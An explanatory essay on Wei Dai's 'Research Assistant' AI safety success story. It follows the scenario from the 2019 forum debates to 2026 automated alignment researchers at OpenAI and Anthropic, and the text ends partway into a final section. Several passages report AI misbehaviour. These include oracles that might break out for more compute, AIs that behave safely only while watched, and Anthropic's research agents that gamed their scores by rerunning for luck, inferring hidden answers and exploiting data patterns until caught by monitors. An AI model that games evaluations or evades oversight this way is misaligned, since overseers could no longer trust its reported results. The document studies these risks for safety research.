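# The Research Assistant Scenario in Wei Dai's "AI Safety 'Success Stories'"

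## The Research Assistant among Wei Dai's five success stories

AI safety research aims to keep powerful AI systems from doing large-scale harm. Much of it concerns alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, and much of it prepares for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Wei Dai's short forum post "AI Safety 'Success Stories'", from September 2019, describes five scenarios for how that work might end well. In one of them, the Research Assistant, a project that is ahead in the race to AGI builds limited AIs and uses them to speed up its own research, which gives it room to prepare a more lasting solution.

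Dai is a computer engineer who has written about AI risk and decision theory for many years. Outside the field, he is known for b-money, a 1998 proposal for digital cash that the Bitcoin white paper cites. In the post, he addressed the problem that safety researchers often gave their long-term goal as something like "safe and efficient AIs" but meant quite different things by it. One might hope for a machine that governs the world well, another for a tool that does a single job and then stops. Dai suggested asking each researcher for a success story, a scenario in which that line of research contributes to a good outcome. He credits the alignment researcher Rohin Shah with first using the phrase this way. The answers would show what the research is for and make it easier to compare how ambitious and difficult different lines of work are.

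### The five stories

Dai lists the stories roughly in the order he came across them. In the Sovereign Singleton, an autonomous AGI with superhuman intelligence takes over the world and optimizes it according to some specification of human values. The specification may be indirect, such as a procedure for working out what people value. An older name for this story is Friendly AI.

The Pivotal Tool is an oracle or a task AGI that performs one limited but decisive act and then waits for further instructions. The forum writer Steve's 2019 post *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research* defines an oracle as an AI that only answers questions; one that could also send emails or control machinery would be an agent. According to the reference page *Task AGI*, a task AGI follows a series of human orders, each limited enough to complete with bounded effort and resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom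 calls such a system a genie and contrasts it with a sovereign, which pursues long-term goals on its own. The two categories in Dai's definition overlap, since the reference page treats oracles as a subtype of task AGI.

The decisive act is a "pivotal act", which alignment researchers deliberately define narrowly as an action that ensures a good long-run outcome or drastically raises the chance of one. Stopping all unsafe AI projects would count, but raising the chance of a good outcome from 50 to 51 percent would not, although it would be very welcome.

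A Corrigible Contender is a semi-autonomous AGI with no long-term preferences of its own. It acts on its understanding of the short-term preferences of some person or group, and it has to compete effectively with other AGIs, including unaligned ones, for resources and eventually for influence over the future.

In the Interim Quality-of-Life Improver, world powers agree to limit the development or deployment of AI, which gives safety researchers time to learn how to build a very safe and highly capable AGI. Meanwhile, people use relatively safe, limited AIs to cure diseases and solve pressing technical problems. Dai thought he got this story from Shah, who replied that his own version left open how much coordination the world would need, since strong agreements might be unnecessary if safe AIs turned out to be competitive anyway.

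In Dai's Research Assistant story, an AGI project with a lead over its competitors may be able to extend that lead by building AIs that help with "either safety or capability" research. These AIs may be oracles, imitations of human researchers, or narrow AIs that only earn money, which the project uses to buy more computing power or hire more people. The assistants "help pave the way" to one of the other stories, which Dai calls more definitive.

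This definition starts with a project that is already ahead and doesn't say how it got there. It specifies what the AIs are for but leaves their design almost entirely open. In *Any further work on AI Safety Success Stories* (2022), a forum user remarked that Dai's post is mostly about the form the AI will take and leaves out the path by which the world gets there. That criticism is fair for the Sovereign Singleton but fits the Research Assistant poorly, because the Research Assistant story is almost entirely about the path.

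*What AI safety problems need solving for safe AI research*, a forum question from November 2019, narrows Dai's scenario to tools for alignment researchers that developers make without reinforcement learning, the method of training a system by reward. The tools range from programs that sort every blog post about alignment by subject to a system that invents designs for a Friendly AI and tries to break them. This version leaves out capability research and the idea of extending one project's lead. A sorting program that anyone can download, for example, helps the whole field without putting any project further ahead.

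### The comparison table

Dai compared the stories on seven points. The columns run from the stories that need the largest capability advantage to those that need none.

| | Sovereign Singleton | Pivotal Tool | Research Assistant | Corrigible Contender | Interim Quality-of-Life Improver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| AI safety ambition / difficulty | Very High | Medium | Low | High | Low |
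| Reliance on human safety | Low | High | Medium | High | Medium |
| Required capability advantage over competing agents | High | High | Low | None | None |
| Tolerates capability trade-off due to safety measures | Yes | Yes | Some | No | Yes |
| Assumes strong global coordination | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Controlled access | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Autonomy means that the AI operates without a human in the loop. The difficulty row gives an estimate of how hard the safety problems are that researchers must solve before the story can happen, and the row below it gives an estimate of how much the story depends on people themselves being "safe", an idea discussed below. Dai calls both rows subjective and invited disagreement about the difficulty ratings. The required advantage is how much more capable the safe AI must be than other agents in the world. Safety measures often leave an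 AI less capable than an unaligned one built with similar resources and technology, and "Yes" in the trade-off row means that the story can survive this loss. Strong global coordination means coordination to stop unaligned competitors from arising. Controlled access means that only a small number of people can use the AI.

The middle rows make most sense together, because every story has to deal with the possibility that a rival builds a more powerful and less careful AI. The Sovereign Singleton and the Pivotal Tool start with a large advantage and use it to keep later competitors from arising, so they can give up some capability for safety. The Interim Quality-of-Life Improver relies on treaties instead. A Corrigible Contender has neither, so it has to be as capable as its rivals and can't give up any capability. The Research Assistant is in between. It needs a small initial advantage, and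 "Some" presumably means that the project can use part of its lead for safety but will lose the lead if it uses too much.

Taken alone, the Research Assistant's column in the table looks attractive because it combines little autonomy, easy safety problems, a small head start and no treaties. Dai himself wondered whether that attractiveness was justified. One reason for doubt is that the column covers only the first stage, and a project that goes on from research assistants to a Sovereign Singleton still has to meet every requirement in that scenario's own column.

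The "Low" for difficulty also depends on how capable the assistants are. Dai includes an oracle in his definitions of both the Pivotal Tool, where he rates the difficulty of the safety problems Medium, and the Research Assistant, where he rates it Low. These ratings are consistent only if the research oracle is the weaker machine. In the discussion under *What AI safety problems need solving for safe AI research*, one participant cited Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), which argues that an oracle with the objective of answering accurately and promptly would have a reason to break out, both to get more computing power and to make its questioners ask easier questions. The person who had asked the question replied that this picture of oracles comes from early theorizing and may not describe real supervised learning systems well. Neither could settle the matter. The "Low" rating clearly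 fits a program that summarizes forum debates, but it may well not fit a system that can design an AGI.

Donald Hobson, a commenter on Dai's post, doubted that the stories divide up research as cleanly as the table suggests. He thought the field was so young that most technical work could contribute to most of the stories. Dai partly agreed but said that particular scenarios do motivate a lot of research. He gave the example of work on safe oracle designs, which he thought was motivated mainly by the Pivotal Tool story.

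### What "reliance on human safety" means

The third row confused readers most. David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, objected that the Pivotal Tool should score low on this row, and added that he did not really understand it. He pictured highly competent, careful developers giving the AI one well-chosen command, which would tell it to let them shut down unsafe AI projects for the foreseeable future, disturb the rest of the world as little as possible, and interpret all this as they intend it. If they succeeded, most later opportunities for human folly would disappear.

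Dai uses "human safety" to mean more than good intentions. Dai argues that many AI safety problems probably have counterparts in people, so designers should not assume that humans are safe and ask only whether the machine is. Machine-learning systems tend to fail on inputs unlike their training data and on inputs designed to fool them. In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be more robust. Even an aligned AI could give people power faster than their moral development can keep up, or offer them pleasures that some part of their motivation cannot resist. It could also come up with wrong but extremely persuasive moral or philosophical arguments while sincerely helping people find out what they want.

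The problem also has a hostile version, in which people use their own AIs to shift other people's values. Dai notes that the attacker has the easier job. An AI can learn to make a target accept a new value because success is easy to measure, but nobody has a clear test that separates manipulation from useful information.

Another commenter answered Krueger with a passage from *Task AGI* about moral hazard, the temptation that power creates for whoever directs the AI. The makers of a sovereign face this temptation mainly during development, when they may not yet have any special power over others, while the users of a task AGI face it for as long as they use it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an influential writer on AI risk and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had made a related argument in *Moral hazards in AGI development* (Yudkowsky, 2016). He counts shorter exposure to temptation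 as one reason to want a sovereign eventually, though he thinks the safety problems may be too hard for the first AGI to be one. He also doubts that oversight would help much, since the overseers face the same temptation.

Krueger still assumed that the developers would be careful. The reply was that he was estimating how likely human failings were to cause trouble, whereas the row is about how much success depends on avoiding that trouble. Similarly, a climber on a single rope relies on it completely, even if the rope is excellent.

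Another reader thought the world would be much safer after a pivotal act. Dai replied that, at that point, there would be an extremely powerful AI that takes human commands, many people and governments would want to get hold of it, and one group's unilateral action would have destabilized geopolitics.

A tool that obeys people therefore depends on their judgement at every use, including after the pivotal act. A sovereign stops taking orders once it is running, but its "Low" rating still means some dependence on people, because its makers can write their own mistakes into the specification of its values.

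Dai did not explain the "Medium" rating for the Research Assistant. People remain in charge of what to investigate and which results to believe, but the assistants are limited and give anyone less power than a Pivotal Tool would. If the next step is a Pivotal Tool, its "High" rating applies from then on.

### Two borderline cases

A trading program that does no research and contains no knowledge of AI can still fit Dai's definition of a Research Assistant. It fits if it earns large sums for a project that is ahead and that spends the profits on computing power or researchers. Because the definition depends on how the money is spent, the same program owned by a hedge fund would be an ordinary business asset. The definition fits less well if the project earns its money by selling the AI to the public, since Dai's table has access restricted to a few people. Customers, some of whom may be competitors,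 could then use the product to speed up their own research.

A safe oracle that answers only questions about alignment is harder to classify, because Dai names oracles under both headings. The narrow meaning of "pivotal" helps here. Alignment researchers have discussed an oracle that can only prove theorems chosen in advance. It would advance mathematics, which is useful for alignment, but its proofs would be one contribution among many and the race to AGI would go on as before. They contrast it with a task AGI that scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs the copies at 10,000 times normal speed. Running the copies would not itself solve alignment, and they might fail, but it counts as pivotal because they could do 500,000 researcher-years of work in one calendar year, while rivals would advance by one year. An assistant that doubled the speed of the same fifty people would yield 100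 researcher-years in that time.

By that standard, the alignment oracle is a Research Assistant while it adds to the project's research, and becomes a Pivotal Tool once it helps so much that competitors can no longer catch up in time to matter. What the project has to achieve first also changes between the two scenarios, with Dai's table raising the safety problems from Low to Medium and the required capability advantage from Low to High.

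Steve described how an oracle might cross that line. People ask it how to build a more powerful successor, make the changes themselves, and repeat until they have an oracle AGI they can ask how to design a safe agent. A commenter objected that an oracle that can reason about uninvented technology is already most of the achievement, and that no one knew how to build one that was not secretly an agent. Steve answered that he was assuming a safe oracle. In 2022 he added a note saying that the post had some errors and no longer reflected his thinking.

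## Is the Research Assistant a good stepping stone?

Dai did not spell out an argument for the conclusion he questioned, that the Research Assistant is "particularly attractive". It needs four premises:

1. Assistants that are limited enough to be safe can still be useful for research.
2. They enlarge the project's lead.
3. The project spends that lead on safety.
4. The resulting research opens the way to a more definitive success story.

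Each premise can fail while the others hold. For example, a project could build harmless and very useful assistants, then use all the time they save to make its AI more powerful.

### Assistants that are both safe and useful

The November 2019 forum question about safe research assistants directly addressed Dai's remark. The questioner also thought people had neglected this path, and grouped possible assistants by how far off the technology seemed. The sorting programs needed only "yesterday's technology", while the systems that invent and attack their own designs would need further breakthroughs. In between, current or near-future methods might produce a chatbot that looks for holes in people's proposals, or a program that summarizes a long debate in a way both debaters find fair.

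The more useful assistants in this range are also riskier. A sorting program is harmless, but it leaves all the thinking to people. Most of the worries in the replies are about assistants at the other end of the range, which might double a project's speed.

The questioner's main safeguard was to avoid reinforcement learning. *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, a post on a related idea, considers systems that learn by predicting hidden parts of their data from the visible parts. It proposes that, under certain constraints, such systems could become safe oracles without ambitions, though the proposal is best read as brainstorming.

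In reply to the question, one participant pointed out that a danger remains even without reinforcement learning. Training can produce a system that searches powerfully for ways to reach some goal, even though its programmers never intended it to. Researchers call this the inner alignment problem. If the system's goal concerns the outside world, it has a reason to acquire computing power and influence, because these help with almost any goal. The questioner answered that a system with preferences only about its own actions need not behave this way. The other participant found that distinction unclear, since an action inside a computer is also a physical state of its memory, which the system might want to control. The questioner disagreed, arguing that an agent that values certain actions has no reason to tamper with its own circuits, just as most people would refuse a pill that turned them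 into a contented psychopath.

The two also disagreed about how pessimistic to be. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rourke had modeled an oracle as an agent that gets its highest reward for escaping. They chose this worst case so that a solution would cover easier cases too. The questioner objected that a machine with the goal of escaping is not an oracle at all, and asked for concrete ways things could go wrong. The objection is fair, because a worst-case model describes what a safeguard has to withstand, not how likely the case is. But the objection doesn't show that the strongest assistants would be safe.

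In *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, Holden Karnofsky, a grantmaker who writes about AI risk, describes one way that training an AI to be safe could fail. Developers penalize the AI for obviously dangerous acts, but they can penalize only what they notice. The AI may therefore learn to avoid such acts only where its overseers would catch and stop it, and this restraint disappears once they no longer can. Karnofsky thinks other training methods might still produce AIs that help a great deal with alignment research, but Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disagrees.

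Much also depends on whether a project's AIs can do useful alignment research before they can escape human control. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, discussing his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* with readers, said he expects AIs capable of escaping control to also be capable of alignment research at the level of the best human experts. One reader doubted this, and thought that a million fast AIs with Stalin's abilities would probably be better at seizing power than at research. Carlsmith allowed that AIs might be able to escape control before they could do research at that level, but did not treat this as the main case.

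More modest assistants have a different weakness. In a 2020 exchange in *All of John_Maxwell's Comments + Replies*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth considered a language model that imitates alignment researchers' writing. If it writes what they would write today, it brings no major progress, because they don't have the solutions. If it writes something else, it has gone beyond its training data, and people have to worry about how it extrapolates. Wentworth called this a "catch-22", though he thought some extrapolation could be useful. The dilemma is less serious for the Research Assistant than it looks, because an assistant that does only what the project's staff would have done anyway, but in half the time, still helps.

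A safe assistant can also do harm by being wrong. Someone replying to the 2019 question argued that the main problem was to keep people from being systematically misled, so assistants had to report their uncertainty as accurately as their results. The questioner thought this valuable but not essential. If an assistant exaggerates the chance that a design will fail, its users waste some time looking for a flaw. If it puts the chance at 5 percent when it is really 95 percent, they have still learned of a flaw they might have missed. But in both examples the assistant gives a warning. An assistant that is too confident that a design is safe does more damage, because its users may stop looking for flaws and build it. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns of this outcome even with AIs that are not scheming (deliberately pursuing hidden goals).

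The first premise is therefore easy to accept for weak assistants, but whether it holds for assistants that could transform a project's research is still an open technical question. Calling those assistants limited doesn't answer it.

### How much the lead grows

Research assistants can increase a project's lead in work done without increasing its lead in calendar time. Suppose Project A is 6 months ahead of its rival, B. Assistants now double A's speed, and B gets equally good ones when it reaches the same point, 6 months later. In the 12 months after A gets its assistants, A does the equivalent of 24 months of unaided work. B does 6 months' worth before its assistants arrive and 12 months' worth afterwards, 18 in all. Including its original head start, A is now 12 months of unaided work ahead. But B also works at double speed now, so it could do that much work in 6 calendar months, the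 same as A's original lead.

This result does not depend on the doubling. As long as B goes through the same stages at the same pace, it stays 6 months behind A, however fast both projects move. Greater speed only increases the amount of research that A can do in those 6 months. If better assistants later made both projects ten times as fast, A's lead would be equal to 60 months of unaided work. That could be enough for a decisive advantage, but A would still have only 6 months to think about how to use it.

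For A's calendar lead to grow, B must get its assistants later than A did, or get worse ones. If B never got any, A would be 18 months ahead after a year, both in work and on the calendar. If A instead sold its assistants to everyone from the first day, it would be only 6 months of work ahead, and B could cover that in 3 months. This is why controlled access matters so much to the scenario. Selling the assistants to anyone could earn A a lot of money and still halve its calendar lead, unless A used the money to speed up its own work enough to compensate.

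### Spending the lead on safety

So far, A has put all its effort into capability. The next table shows A's position after 12 months if it puts part of that effort into safety and B puts none. Capability progress is measured in months of unaided work from B's starting point.

| A's effort on safety | A's capability progress | B's capability progress | A's lead on the calendar | A's safety work, in unaided months |
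|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 18 | 6 months | 0 |
| A quarter | 24 | 18 | 3 months | 6 |
| Half | 18 | 18 | None | 12 |

Each month's worth of work that A spends on safety shortens its 12-month lead by a month, so A can do 12 months' worth of safety work before B catches up, whatever share of its effort goes to safety. If that share is one half, the lead lasts 24 months, and if it is one quarter, 48 months. But by month 48 both projects have far more capable AIs, and the same 12 months' worth of safety work has to be enough for those.

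Without assistants, the same lead would allow only 6 months of safety work. The assistants double that to 12 months, but selling them to B on the first day would bring it back down to 6. The "Some" in the trade-off row of Dai's table therefore has a limit, which depends on the size of the lead and how long the project keeps its assistants to itself.

The scenario doesn't require the project to use its lead this way. A project that used every assistant to build stronger AI would still fit Dai's definition. A project also can't observe its rival's progress directly, and if it overestimates B's progress, it will be tempted to use none of its lead for safety. The third premise is about how the people in charge will behave under competition, so research on assistants can't establish it.

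### Whether capability research speeds up more

The illustration also assumes that assistants speed up capability and alignment research equally. One comment on Carlsmith's essay gave two reasons to doubt this. First, developers can ultimately measure capability by fairly objective results, such as revenue or, later, the world's production of chips and electricity, but they have to judge alignment by human opinion, which may be faulty. Second, developers can try again after a failed attempt at greater capability, but a failure of alignment may be permanent.

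The commenter concluded that there is an "irreducible logical risk": capability research may be easier to automate than alignment research as a fact of logic or mathematics, in which case work on automating alignment could lower the risk only so far. Because there is no agreed way to estimate this risk, the people who worry about it least will push ahead fastest. The only remedy the commenter saw for society as a whole was norms or laws that slow capability research.

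Carlsmith replied that he basically agreed. He thought it very possible that capability research is easier to automate, was very worried about the least cautious developers, and considered restraint extremely important even if automated alignment research succeeds. But he thought the difficulty applied to only some alignment work, because a lot of it resembles ordinary science, where people have a decent record of judging results and companies have commercial reasons to automate the work. He was more worried about the part that resembles philosophy.

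*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note that a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute wrote for colleagues, explains the asymmetry in more detail. It starts from a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to patients shows whether it works, but a failure may kill them. Tests in a petri dish are safe but may not predict what happens in a patient.

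For capability research, the trade-off is mild. A developer could train an AI to maximize the value of a simulated trading account, then a real one, then a whole company by any legal means. The financial and legal risks rise at each step, but even at the last step, a reckless developer can learn from several attempts. Work that is hard to grade directly still has measurable effects later. For example, it is hard to judge whether a research idea is good, but a good one eventually improves benchmark scores.

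Alignment may have no such safe steps, because nobody can release a misaligned superintelligence, watch the catastrophe and then correct the training. An indirect substitute is to reward research that looks good to human evaluators, but this could produce work that only looks good. The researcher claims only that the feedback in capability research is not the dangerous part, not that automating this research is safe, since the result may be a misaligned AI.

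The strength of this argument depends on how much experiments on today's systems reveal about much more capable ones. If AI improves in small steps, researchers can test each generation's alignment methods on the next before much is at stake. One reader of the note was reassured that progress has been continuous so far, and added that people also find alignment research hard without a measurable goal. That is true, but the asymmetry remains because people already have a measurable goal for capability research.

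The structure of the work may widen the difference further. *Desiderata of good problems to hand off to AIs* distinguishes parallel research, which many workers can pursue at once, from serial research, in which one central problem holds up the rest. Much experimental safety work is parallel, but most theoretical work on the nature of intelligence is serial. A thousand extra assistants would help far less with serial work, unless each one thinks faster or better than the people it joins.

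Suppose instead that the assistants still double the speed of capability research but make safety research only 1.2 times as fast. If A divides its effort equally between the two, by the time B catches up at month 12, A has done 12 months' worth of capability work and only 7.2 months' worth of safety work. Without assistants, B would also have caught up at month 12, but A would have done 6 months' worth of each. With assistants, A has done slightly more safety research, but it needs to make a considerably more advanced system safe.

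This argument against relying on assistants to win a race doesn't imply that safety researchers should refuse to use them. If rivals automate capability research anyway, A would get even less safety research done without assistants. Carlsmith makes this point in *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, where he imagines huge numbers of AIs advancing capability while safety work depends on a small number of slow humans. In that situation, unless the safety problem turns out to be easy, someone has to hold capability back very firmly. He therefore thinks people should try extremely hard to automate alignment research, despite the many ways it could fail.

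### What comes after the assistants

Even if the first three premises hold, the project faces the difficulties of whichever success story comes next, and some of those difficulties conflict with the third premise. A Sovereign Singleton or a Pivotal Tool needs a large capability advantage, but every month spent on safety shrinks that advantage. In the illustration, the project that gives half its effort to safety has 12 months' worth of safety research at month 12 but no advantage left, so it would have to act earlier, with less research done.

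A Corrigible Contender would require the assistants to find safety methods that barely reduce performance. Faster technical research does not produce the treaties that an Interim Quality-of-Life Improver needs, although convincing evidence of danger might help the negotiators.

Moving from one stage to the next is itself risky, and Wentworth and the forum writer John_Maxwell disagreed about how risky. Maxwell hoped that people would have to solve only the safety problems the assistant itself depends on, and that the assistant would help with the rest. He also suggested using it immediately to design a safer system, so that people would gamble only once. To Wentworth, this sounded like solving the main alignment problems first and then getting help with the minor ones. He counted two gambles, one in building the assistant and one in using it to design its successor, and thought the second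 had many unknown dangers. The assistant adds value at that stage only if it reasons about things too complex for its users, and then they can't fully check the design it gives them.

Wentworth expected AI to help with at least some alignment problems, but he had not heard a convincing argument that leaving them to future tools makes a good outcome more likely. The tools would have to make aligned AI easier to build relative to unaligned AI, and speeding up research in general does not do that.

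## Automated alignment researchers compared with the 2019 scenario

When Dai asked in 2019 whether the Research Assistant was a good stepping stone, no AI could run a research project. By 2026, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic were doing research tasks that would take a person hours or days, and both companies hoped such agents would help solve alignment. An automated alignment researcher is an agent that proposes, runs and analyzes alignment research largely by itself.

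### Plans from 2022 to 2024

In April 2022, Ought, a non-profit that built the AI research tool Elicit, announced the *Prize for Alignment Research Tasks*, which offered $200 to $2,000 for each accepted description, with examples, of a task that AI might do for alignment researchers. The announcement quotes Dai's question and follows it with three answers. Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI, favored automating alignment research with "sufficiently aligned" AI systems. Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center thought that getting good alignment research out of early AIs was about as important as doing the research directly. Yudkowsky thought that any AI able to do such powerful work would be dangerous because of that ability, and he compared asking for a safely weak one to asking for "nonwet water".

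Ought suspected that people disagreed partly because they had different tasks in mind. Everyone accepted that AI could help a little, but the hard tasks that remained might still limit overall progress. If AI did 70 percent of alignment research instantly and none of the rest, research overall would go only about 3.3 times as fast. Ought also preferred tasks that would help alignment more than capability. It noted that turning a rough proposal into code for an experiment helps both, while checking philosophical reasoning about human values might help alignment more.

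Leike argued that people do not need to solve all of alignment themselves. In his view, they need an AI that is aligned and capable enough to help align its successor, and they can check its work because judging research is usually easier than producing it. This is much like the second half of Dai's scenario, in which assistants prepare the way for something more definitive, but it does not require a project that is ahead of its rivals. Nothing shows that Leike took the idea from Dai. Ought thanked Leike for comments on the prize announcement, so he had probably seen Dai's question by then, but the announcement already quoted Leike's own view.

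OpenAI turned the idea into a program in July 2023. Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, led a new Superalignment team that aimed to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. Ten months later, in May 2024, both leaders left and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. This is a discouraging precedent for anyone who hopes that a leading project will use its lead to work on safety, because few companies have made such a specific promise.

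Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, another member of the Superalignment team, both moved to Anthropic. They helped run Anthropic's first large experiment with automated alignment researchers, on a problem that the Superalignment team had posed in 2023. The connection between OpenAI's program and Anthropic's agents is therefore well documented, but the prize is the only documented connection to Dai's post.

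### OpenAI's automated research intern

OpenAI later set a broader goal. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted an AI research assistant at the level of an intern by September 2026 and a more capable automated researcher by March 2028, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had met the first goal. OpenAI uses "research intern" to mean a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

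The automated researcher that OpenAI plans for 2028 is supposed to advance both deep learning and alignment. OpenAI argues that such a system "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". This plan is closer to Dai's "either safety or capability" than the Superalignment team's goal was, and it leaves open how much of the work will go to safety.

By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every workday of its research staff. As eWeek pointed out, this measures how much work OpenAI gives its agents, not how many people they could replace. People still set priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to scale up or pause a system. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. Over the preceding six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four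 to eight hours.

A second report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), followed on November 18. It estimated that on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded without help 46 percent of the time in October, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work, with a rate of 79 percent for watching training runs for problems but 25 percent for writing the code that runs and serves models.

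OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents. That could bias the trend either way. Researchers who trust the agents more may give them harder tasks, which would hide some of the improvement, while researchers who have learned what agents are good at may assign easier ones.

The same report found that the amount of work going into safety and alignment increased 77 percent from January to September, the largest absolute rise of any research area. OpenAI attributed this shift toward safety to new hires, staff moving into safety work, and the aftermath of a security incident in July. None of these figures measures how good the agents are at alignment research.

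### A weak teacher and a strong student

Anthropic tested that directly, using the problem of weak-to-strong supervision. This is a small-scale version of a future in which people have to supervise AIs more capable than themselves. A weak AI stands in for the people. It labels training examples, often wrongly, and a stronger AI learns from those labels. Researchers then check whether the stronger AI copies the weak AI's mistakes or does better than it.

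Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), published in April, scores methods by the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

W is the weak teacher's test score, S is the strong student's score after learning from the teacher, and C is the score the student would reach if it had learned from correct labels. A PGR of 0 means that the student does no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means that it does as well as it would have with correct labels. If the teacher gets 60 percent of the answers right and C is 80 percent, a PGR of 0.23 means that the student gets about 65 percent right, and a PGR of 0.97 means that it gets just over 79 percent right.

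The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the task for five more days, a total of 800 hours, and reached 0.97. Each copy had its own workspace and access to a forum for sharing findings, a store for code, and a server that scored its ideas. The copies' work cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour per agent.

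The comparison favors the agents somewhat. They started with the researchers' code, and they could invent methods while the two people were tuning existing ones. But the difference is far too large for these advantages to explain fully, and the agents' methods were real ideas. One method, which had a PGR of 0.75, kept only the half of the training examples whose labels best fitted the way the strong model already organized its inputs. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues called this method alien but found most of the others simple and intuitive.

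People made a limited but important contribution by giving each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as looking at the model's internal workings or reweighting the data. Without these hints, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and stopped improving at a little under three times the human score. The agents also did worse when people told them exactly what steps to follow. When they chose their own steps, they tended to try an idea in a small test before running a full one.

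It is less clear how far the methods generalize. Anthropic tried the agents' two best methods on data the agents had not worked on. The best one recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, still double the human baseline. The second recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made the coding results worse. These figures are better evidence than the 0.97, because the agents reached that score with unlimited submissions to the scoring server and so could fit their methods to the test.

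One of the agents' methods brought no statistically significant gain when tried on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The announcement calls this method the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one with a PGR of 0.78, so the trial probably provides little evidence about the method that reached 0.97. Wen and colleagues suspected that they had not drawn a strong enough signal out of the larger model, but they also warned that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular data and models they work with.

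The agents also tried to game the score. Some found patterns in the data that revealed the answers without help from the teacher, some reran a method until chance produced a good result, and some worked out hidden answers from changes in their scores. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and when they closed one loophole the agents found others. The researchers disqualified the entries they caught. People still had to check how the agents got their results, even though the problem had been chosen for its clear measure of success.

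Most alignment problems have no such clear score, so Anthropic did not conclude that its models were general-purpose alignment scientists. It hopes that agents will discover weak-to-strong methods that work widely, which researchers can then use to train agents to judge vaguer research. This use of agents is a stepping stone in Dai's sense.

### Ten measurable failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) moved from a stand-in problem to actual alignment failures. It covered ten that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to try to train it out of a small open model. Each method got about 30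 minutes of training on one graphics processor. The agents could not train the small model to copy a stronger one.

The score resembles PGR. For each benchmark, it measures the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that a method closes. It then combines these shares with a geometric mean, so a method scores zero if there is even one benchmark it fails to improve. A separate check rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

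The agents closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, their top method also improved a benchmark they had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. The results transferred better than in April, perhaps because the agents had to do well on three to five benchmarks at once. When they worked on only one, the results did not generalize.

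For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years in the field submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The study does not treat this as a direct contest, because the agents could test and improve their ideas while the researchers could not, and because the agents' score is the best of roughly 150 attempts and so partly reflects luck. The scoring rule must have added to the researchers' disadvantage, since an untested idea that misses on one benchmark gets nothing.

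Anthropic's summary makes the difference between the agents and the researchers look larger than it was. For deception, it compares the agents' 85 percent of the gap with the researchers' 20 percent, but the 20 percent is an average over six people's proposals. The agents' best method did only 20 percent better than the best of those proposals.

Chen and colleagues also ran the agents 30 times with a researcher's idea as the starting point and 30 times without. The two groups did about equally well, and giving five agents five different human ideas did not help either. Different starting points did help a lot in April, but those hints were vague and served mainly to keep the agents working on different ideas, whereas in August each agent had to try a specific proposal first.

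The result also doesn't show that the agents could do without human research, because every run began with a survey of the published literature. On sycophancy, 98 percent of the agents' methods built on one published technique. In a single run without the survey, the sycophancy score fell from 29 to 21 percent. Experienced researchers may have had little to add because the agents had already read their papers.

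A smaller trial came closer to the purpose of a Research Assistant. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 5 to fix all ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a model slightly more capable than Sonnet 5. This version had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions, and the best closed 65 percent of the gap in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behavior. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72 percent. A weaker AI therefore did useful alignment work on a stronger one, though only on failures that people had already identified and learned to measure. Nobody tested whether the improvement would survive further training on other tasks.

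Monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4 percent), a lower rate than in April. In most of these, the agents resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to escape detection, and that an agent more intent on reward might. They also expect harder failures to appear only in tasks that last for days, which would slow each experiment and could leave alignment research behind capability research.

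### The seven rows in 2026

As in Dai's scenario, OpenAI and Anthropic both want limited AIs to do research now so that people can align more powerful ones later. But the companies are working under conditions that differ from the Research Assistant column of his table in several rows.

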